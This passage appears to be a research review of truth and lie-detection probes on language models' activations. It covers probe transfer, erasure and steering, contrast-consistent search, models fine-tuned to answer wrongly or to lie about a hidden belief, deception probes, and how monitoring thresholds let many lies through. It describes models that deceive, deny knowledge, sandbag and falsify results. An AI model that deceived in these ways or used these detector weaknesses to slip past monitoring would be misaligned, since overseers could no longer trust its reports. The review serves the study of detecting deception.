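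The close fit is less surprising given that one of the two probes in each comparison was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly. A probe whose scores closely match that probe's must also classify the domain well. The relationship also held in simulations with artificial data, where R² was at least 0.957 for the new measure and at most 0.553 for the old one, so it mostly reflects how linear probes work rather than how language models represent truth. The new measure is also impractical for predicting transfer, because anyone with enough labels to train the second probe could use them to test the first one directly.

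It weakens arguments that rest only on the angle between directions, but not those that rest on probes failing to transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance, between 0.18 and 0.47, on HaluEval, a set of invented or unsupported answers, while new probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions for the two datasets also had an ordinary cosine similarity of only 0.08, but it is the below-chance scores that show the probes disagree.

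Similarly, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a direction learned from school science questions improved accuracy on biology questions by about 20 points in two models. The same direction reduced accuracy by between 11 and 27 points on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation of a text. The paper attributes this to the directions for the two tasks being orthogonal or slightly opposed. The drop is good evidence that one direction doesn't serve both tasks, but it is little evidence about truth, because HellaSwag doesn't test whether statements are true.

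### Before and after chat training

Sycophantic answers were easier to detect in models that hadn't yet been trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the sycophantic set in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions of the truth and sycophancy probes were also less similar in the chat versions.

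Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their evidence is a correlation and doesn't show that one causes the other. In the Qwen models, the effect appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights. Even in the base models, a score of 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector.

The result complicates Burns's hope that more advanced models would represent truth simply, because the usual final stage of training seems to make models represent one kind of false answer differently from the rest. More encouragingly, *The Confidence Manifold* found that training probes on several datasets together improved transfer to two other sets of questions by 23 to 42 points in three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about five points in the GPT-2 family. GPT-2 is much older, so the difference may not be due to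 instruction tuning.

### Erasing directions

To look for both general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues used a procedure that they call Stratified INLP:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together and scale its direction v to length 1.
2. Remove that direction by replacing each activation vector x with x − (v · x)v.
3. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat to get several general directions at right angles to one another.
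4. Do the same with groups of domains that still share information, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements.
5. Do the same with one domain at a time to find the directions specific to it.

The first three steps are Roger's repeated search with labelled probes instead of CCS. The first general direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain, and the next few were also accurate in every domain. After the general and group directions were erased, the remaining directions still worked well in their own domains but mostly fell to about chance in the others.

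The number of general directions is little evidence of the number of features, for the same reason as with Roger's twenty probes. The specific directions do differ in function, because each fails outside its own domain, but they may not all concern truth. Each comes from a single dataset, mostly written by Gemini, and a quirk in how Gemini made statements false would also help a probe only within that dataset. Ying and colleagues list the risk of such spurious features as a limitation.

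In a second experiment, they used LEACE, which removes all linearly available information about one set of labels. They erased truth for one kind of statement at a time and trained new probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while probes for the other kinds remained nearly perfect on their own data. However, some of these probes no longer transferred to certain domains, and those domains depended on which kind had been erased.

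This result is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Burns's remark that there is "functionally one truth-like feature". If a single direction carried all the information about truth, erasing that information for definitions would have erased it for empirical facts too. Roger's removal experiment couldn't test this, because it didn't check whether the direction for one kind of truth also carried the others.

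Ying and colleagues then fitted a model to find which combination of shared directions would best reproduce their transfer and erasure results. The model assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains, such as one for ethical, definitional and logical statements. It assigned less capacity to fully general and fully specific directions, although Stratified INLP had found both. The fit assumes that a probe's performance is a sum of contributions from separate groups of directions, so it is better evidence that domains partly share directions than of the exact pattern of sharing.

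### Steering along them

To test whether a model uses such directions, Ying and colleagues added some to the activations at layer 15 of Llama-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Their measure was the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

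They tested 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction, which they had found by applying Stratified INLP to their own datasets and some earlier ones. On average, the specific directions raised the measure by 0.05, which means the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered the measure by 0.07, so this relative probability fell by about 7%. The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but raised the probability of the wrong one more.

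These effects are small, and comparing them with the effects of random directions would help in judging them. They were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the interventions change the model's confidence but don't reliably change its answers.

Erasure found general directions, which separate true from false in every domain, but steering gave no sign that the model uses the general direction to recall facts. One possible reason is that a joint probe adds up several specific directions, and the model uses only those. Another is that the steering test covered only factual questions, while the general direction was also fitted to sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, which supports the second explanation.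 The two experiments also used different models.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) found a similar advantage for specific directions in a different setting. On a task about colours, directions learned from that task closed 74% of a gap in the model's behaviour, while directions learned from a task about materials closed 21%. On the materials task, its own directions closed 57% and the colour directions closed 9%. A direction can therefore lose most of its influence on a new task but still keep some.

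How probes are trained may add to the disagreement. Suppose truth changes only the first of two activations, while the formality of the text changes both equally. A good probe subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel formality, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the activations raises truth by two units but also lowers formality by one. Adding the mean-difference direction instead would change only truth, if true and false statements are equally formal.

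Such gaps between probe weights and mean differences can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes that detect a property other than truth. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its activation pattern, Σw, was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. The activation pattern was nearly identical to the mean difference, with a median similarity of 0.99. The gap may explain why the mean-difference direction usually had more influence than the logistic regression direction in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. It can't explain why Ying and colleagues' specific directions did better than their general one, since both kinds came from probes.

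### Directions that shift with context

In most of these experiments, the input is a single statement, but in normal use other text comes first. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how preceding text affects truth probes in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They placed a premise before each statement and labeled it correct or incorrect. For example, the premise might be that December falls in winter in New York, and the statement that New York's days are shortest in December. Other premises were irrelevant or were random letters.

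They trained some probes on statements alone and others on statements that followed a relevant premise. The table shows each probe's percentage accuracy on statements with a premise, at its most accurate layer in Llama-2-7B. EntailmentBank contains school science questions, and SNLI contains descriptions of pictures that aren't given to the model.

| Probe | EntailmentBank, trained without premises | EntailmentBank, trained with premises | SNLI, trained without premises | SNLI, trained with premises |
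|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71 | 91 | 73 | 95 |
| Logistic regression | 93 | 96 | 85 | 95 |
| Mean difference | 89 | 89 | 88 | 94 |

CCS did about as well as the labelled probes when trained on statements in context, but much worse when trained on statements alone and tested on statements in context. At one layer, a CCS probe trained on EntailmentBank statements alone got 34% right when a premise preceded each statement, so it usually got true and false the wrong way round. This supports Burns's view that a method without labels should be trained directly on the cases of interest, though someone still has to choose the layer, and the layers in the table were chosen using labels.

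All the probes responded to relevant premises. For logistic regression trained without premises on EntailmentBank, a supporting premise raised a statement's average probability of being true from 0.50 to 0.78, and a contradicting one lowered it to 0.24. But irrelevant premises also had an effect. Schouten and colleagues measured it by

|p(with irrelevant premise) − p(alone)| / |p(with relevant premise) − p(alone)|

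If a relevant premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and a string of random letters raises it to 0.7, the letters have 0.67 times the effect of the premise. This ratio should be zero, since random letters are irrelevant. For CCS and logistic regression trained without premises, it was about 1 on EntailmentBank, so random letters moved the output about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced the ratio to about 0.5. Schouten and colleagues conclude that current probes don't justify attributing beliefs to the models.

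They also found no layer at which a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises, so these models seem to have no entirely separate record of how they would judge a statement without the surrounding text. If the truth direction itself shifts with what the text asserts, a CCS probe that follows Alice's stated opinion in the experiments with Alice may not have found a separate feature for her beliefs.

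*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones. The drop in CCS's accuracy shows that context can make a practical difference, though the angle in early layers alone doesn't show that the directions classify statements differently.

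CCS was also unstable in Schouten and colleagues' experiments. Its direction varied a lot from layer to layer, and some of its 30 runs from different starting points never reached a good solution. They proposed a variant that looks for a plane in which the two texts of a pair are mirror images. With θ scaled to length 1, it minimises the average of

‖x⁺ − (x⁻ − 2(θ · x⁻)θ)‖² = ‖x⁺ − x⁻‖² + 4(θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻)

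The first term on the right doesn't depend on θ, so the method searches for the direction along which the two scores have the most negative average product. Schouten and Bloem later maximised the same quantity with their formula, apart from a difference in normalisation. After 1,000 training steps, every run had the same accuracy, somewhat lower than that of CCS in the table above.

Schouten and colleagues then moved the activations of a premise along a truth direction in Llama-2-13B and measured the effect on the next statement. Making a premise look less true lowered the probability of statements that followed from it and raised the probability of statements that contradicted it, by about ten percentage points at most. The label-free mirror-image direction and the mean-difference direction both had larger effects than the logistic regression direction. A search without labels can therefore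 find a direction that a model uses to infer one statement's truth from another's, even though the same direction also responds to irrelevant text.

### Why a model might form a truth direction

Sensitivity to context is what one would expect if models track truth in order to predict text. Ravfogel and colleagues built their tiny model around this idea. Each training example contained two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both were correct, and otherwise both had random answers. A model that can tell which case it is in will predict the second answer better. With a very large number of possible answers, the saving in prediction loss is the entropy of the true-or-false variable,

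H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is greatest when half of the examples are true.

The model detects falsehood by comparing the answer in the text with the answer it has stored. After processing "France" and "Paris", it adds a vector for the stored answer and subtracts a vector for the answer in the text. If the answers match, the vectors cancel. If the text has "Rome" instead, both vectors remain, and the overall activation vector becomes longer.

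A linear probe can't separate true from false texts by the length of their activations alone, but it can after the model rescales those activations to a standard length, as language models generally do. Suppose that every text has a shared component of length 1, and that the mismatch in a false text adds a component of length 2 at right angles to it. The total length is then 1 for true texts and √5, or about 2.24, for false ones. After rescaling, the shared component is 1 for true texts and 0.45 for false ones, which a linear probe can detect. This difference also makes the model more confident in its memory after a true statement than after a false one.

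In a version of the model trained on 99% true examples, memorisation took fewer than 1,000 batches, but the linear separation appeared only after about 7,500. Small models trained on ordinary sentences showed the same sequence. As the theory predicts, Llama-3-8B made the correct answer to a fact more than four times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the mean-difference direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. That direction came from sentences about a single relation, the languages people speak, so the result fits Ying and colleagues' finding that specific directions steer better.

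The theory assumes that false statements tend to appear together. Ravfogel and colleagues support this with news articles, in which two events labelled "certainly false" appear together about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label means that, according to the article, the event did not happen, and a sentence reporting that an attack did not take place can be true. The finding is therefore that denials tend to appear together, which is weaker evidence for the theory.

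Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their small models on one relation at a time and left open whether the direction would generalise to others. Their theory therefore explains why a truth direction might exist within one domain, but not why it should be universal. It also defines the true answer as the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data, so a model that learned this way would not distinguish a popular misconception from a fact.

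## Tests on models that give false answers

Defenders of contrast-consistent search (CCS) hoped above all that it would recover the truth when a model's output was false. Most experiments on truth directions can't test this, because when a model answers correctly, a probe that only detects the answer it is about to give looks like a probe for truth. Researchers have therefore tried to make models give false answers by misleading them, training them to make mistakes, giving them characters to play or pressing them to lie.

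### Misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues made the first attempt at such a test. They put absurd answers in the prompt for six models to imitate, but this clearly misled only UnifiedQA.

CCS did more than copy that model's output. With the absurd answers in the prompt, UnifiedQA got 29.1% of the questions wrong and CCS got 16.2% wrong. CCS therefore correctly answered at least 44% of the questions UnifiedQA missed (12.9 of the 29.1 percentage points), even if all of its own errors were among them. With the ordinary prompt, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 9%.

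CCS sometimes worked best on a model's middle layers, and it could work when the model's outputs weren't very informative. This gave Burns and colleagues another reason to think that CCS uses something other than the answer the model is about to give. But even UnifiedQA still answered most questions correctly.

### Quirky models

A stronger test needs a model that makes systematic mistakes on questions it can answer correctly. EleutherAI tested its adjustable formula on the Quirky Models benchmark, which has 12 tasks and a set of models for them. These models were fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contains "Alice".

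Suppose a model adds correctly when the prompt mentions Alice, but always gives a sum one too high when it mentions Bob. For 12 + 7, it answers 19 with Alice and 20 with Bob. A probe for truth should accept 19 in both cases, while a probe for the model's output should accept 19 with Alice and 20 with Bob. EleutherAI trained its probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers and can trust the model only some of the time.

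The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. EleutherAI used a rule proposed by Mallen and colleagues in 2023, which picks the first layer where a probe achieves 95% of its best improvement over chance on data like its training data. If the best AUROC is 0.90, for instance, the improvement is 0.40, and the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88. At that layer, every version of the formula that rewarded variance worked well, with or without labels. The much lower scores of 0.61 to 0.65 are averages over all layers, including early ones, where the model may not have computed the answer yet, and late ones, which may mainly hold the answer it is about to give.

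These results support the defenders. The probes were trained only on cases in which the model was truthful, yet they still favoured the right answers when it wasn't, and on harder questions. Contrast-pair PCA did almost as well as the labelled mean-difference direction, so labels added little, although EleutherAI used them to decide which end of each direction meant "true". The published results don't include CCS itself.

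But a trained-in quirk is an easy test. The model still has to compute the right answer for Alice, so the easiest change may be to leave that computation alone and alter only the final answer when "Bob" appears. The training doesn't reward the model for hiding what it has computed. The researchers also knew that Alice's prompts produced truthful answers, whereas someone worried about a deceptive model wouldn't know when its answers were truthful. In one respect the test was harder than necessary, because EleutherAI read the activations at the answer, a position the fine-tuning hadn't covered.

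### Probes for the intention to deceive

Since 2025, much of the work has used probes trained on labelled examples to detect deception instead of truth. That year, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model the same factual statements with instructions to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. They trained a logistic regression probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the text used for training might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the statement true or false.

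Such a probe learns what the instruction changes, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe as deceptive intent in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Detecting deceptive intent could be very useful, but it wouldn't reveal the right answer or be direct evidence that the model represents one.

The probe did well at first, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. But it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets and got an average AUROC of only 0.689. They then wrote other pairs of instructions, each aimed at a particular kind of deception, and trained a probe on each pair. The table shows AUROC on five of the datasets. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to contradict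 what they say elsewhere.

| Dataset | Original instructions | Best of the targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

On known facts, the original probe ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies more than half the time. The last column gives an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best instructions for each dataset by looking at the test results. The single pair of instructions that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but probes trained on another kind of deception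 missed much of it.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many deceptive replies when false alarms must be rare. A monitor that checks millions of replies must raise very few false alarms, so researchers often set the threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at that rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of the average for each reply. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies on the role-playing dataset.

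A probe that catches 73.2% of lies could still raise many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, the probe would catch about 73 of them and flag about 999 honest replies, so only about 7% of the flagged replies would be lies.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much detection can depend on the threshold. Its probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. The cases came from Gemini agents, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' records. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but not anything represented only in Gemini's activations.

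### Characters with false beliefs

von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. By this standard, a model that plays a conspiracy theorist and calls the Moon landing a hoax is lying, although it may only be doing what the user asked. The researchers chose this definition because users see the same falsehood either way.

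The researchers collected 8,916 replies from three models. At first, the true replies came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character in the prompt. In a second version, they placed both replies after the character's prompt. They also built tests in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it, such as following instructions. In one, the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe compared the correct answer "(13)" with the wrong answer "[11]", although only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

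The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
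| Paired honest and dishonest replies (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are versions of the probes that Marks, Tegmark, Bürger and their colleagues had trained on statements about cities and translations. Bürger is also a co-author of the new study. Putting the statements into chat format was enough for the probe to work fairly well on the characters, but both versions almost always scored the wrong answer in square brackets higher than the right answer without brackets.

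The new probe was trained on similar statements, plus questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. The labels still marked the right answer as true, so the probe couldn't succeed by tracking the answer the instructions called for. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive, because the characters were not in its training data.

That score supports the idea that models still represent the truth while giving false answers. A simple linear probe could detect what Llama would ordinarily say was true, even within a flat-earther's prompt. The new probe also scored at least 0.900 on the other two models.

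The result is less encouraging for a search without labels. In the arithmetic example, a feature for truth accepts 13 and rejects 11, while a feature for compliance does the reverse. Both are perfectly consistent, so the CCS loss can't distinguish them, and CCS doesn't use the labels that helped the new probe. None of the eight earlier probes in the study was a CCS probe, so it is unknown how often CCS would find the compliance feature.

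Other distractions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect in all three tests of competing features, but scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

### The same words, honest or not

Comparing lies with honest replies that have exactly the same words can also rule out superficial clues. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies produced by four models. The models had denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, though they had shown in other conversations that they knew them. Nearly all the lies were denials, so on Llama 3.3 70B a detector that only checked whether a reply denied knowledge would score an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

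Al Zami and colleagues therefore picked out the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. To separate them, they built a direction from 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted denial after every question, averaged the activations over the denial, and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

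This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Directions built from deceptive and honest role-play mainly tracked the wording of a reply. When lies and honest replies used the same words, these directions did little or no better than random ones on most of the models.

Differences between the questions themselves might have influenced the result, since a text classifier could tell the two groups of 60 apart 95% of the time. The classifier was right 86% of the time on a more closely matched set, and a direction built from that set met all 11 criteria that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

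This comes close to what Burns wanted, because the direction needs no labelled lies and detects knowledge despite denials in the output. But it only indicates whether the model knows an answer, not which answer is right. It also uses the same question template and scripted denials as the benchmark, and its success outside these controlled comparisons depended partly on that wording. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

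Some of the labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked another Liars' Bench dataset, based on the same kind of hazardous question, using a model trained to answer without refusing. Its answer differed from the recorded one for 34% of the examples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. Some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

### Models trained to lie

A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may still believe it is blue. It may instead now believe the claim, or have learned to repeat it without a belief either way. A probe that detects no lie would be right in the last two cases. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models with hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

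They therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. To check that a reply was a lie, they looked for the hidden belief in the model's reasoning and discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. One kind of model assumes the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows, then denies this in its reply. On new questions where gender was relevant but not asked about, the two versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief in 78% of cases on average.

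The table compares lies that these models told after training with lies that ordinary models told when prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed as honest, so 0.5 is chance. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, AUROC |
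|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's recipe | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

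The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but its threshold, which was set on ordinary replies, no longer separated the two. Fine-tuning wasn't the main cause, because the same probe also scored 0.5 when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make a model without the fine-tuning hide the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so the fine-tuning probably made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

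Detectors worked better on more capable models, at least when a prompt told the models to lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and detection was between 0.41 and 0.71, depending on the detector. This agrees with Burns's expectation that better models would represent truth in a more accessible way, but Cooney and colleagues didn't test whether the trend extends to lies that models were trained to tell. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might still help as part of a wider audit.

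More varied training data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on a highly diverse collection of falsehoods effectively detect sabotage and deception that the model doesn't put into words. Its tests include long records of agents at work and models lying about a hidden goal. But these probes use labels, like those in the table.

### Questions nobody had answered

The researchers knew the right answers in all these tests. Burns's prediction was about questions that no human can answer, and for several years nobody could check a model's answers to those. The closest evidence came from internal coherence maximisation, which searches for coherent labels and guessed the sex of blog authors far better than human annotators did. But the true answers were on record there too, and the method produced labels instead of reading a direction from the activations.

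Mathematics now offers a better test. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, written in the proof-checking language Lean. The models resolved 147 of them with a budget of $50 per attempt. With $200 per attempt, the best model resolved 44% of a random sample of 100. Most of the conjectures were probably open because they had received little attention, not because they were beyond human ability, but nobody had labeled them true or false.

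One could train CCS on a model's activations for each conjecture and its negation, recorded before the model attempts a proof, and compare the answers with the proofs and disproofs that models find later. No published study appears to have done this. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model may not represent the answer until it has searched for a proof. After a successful search, the proof gives the answer, so a probe would be needed only if the model hid or misreported the result.

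Conjectures also pose a problem for Burns's first way of telling a model's belief from human opinion, which assumes that the feature for human opinion will be close to 50% on questions too hard for people. People usually propose a conjecture because they expect it to be true, so a probe for human opinion might confidently answer "true" almost every time. It would then be right on almost every conjecture that a model later proved. The disproved conjectures would be the most informative, because on those a probe for human opinion and a probe for truth should give opposite answers.
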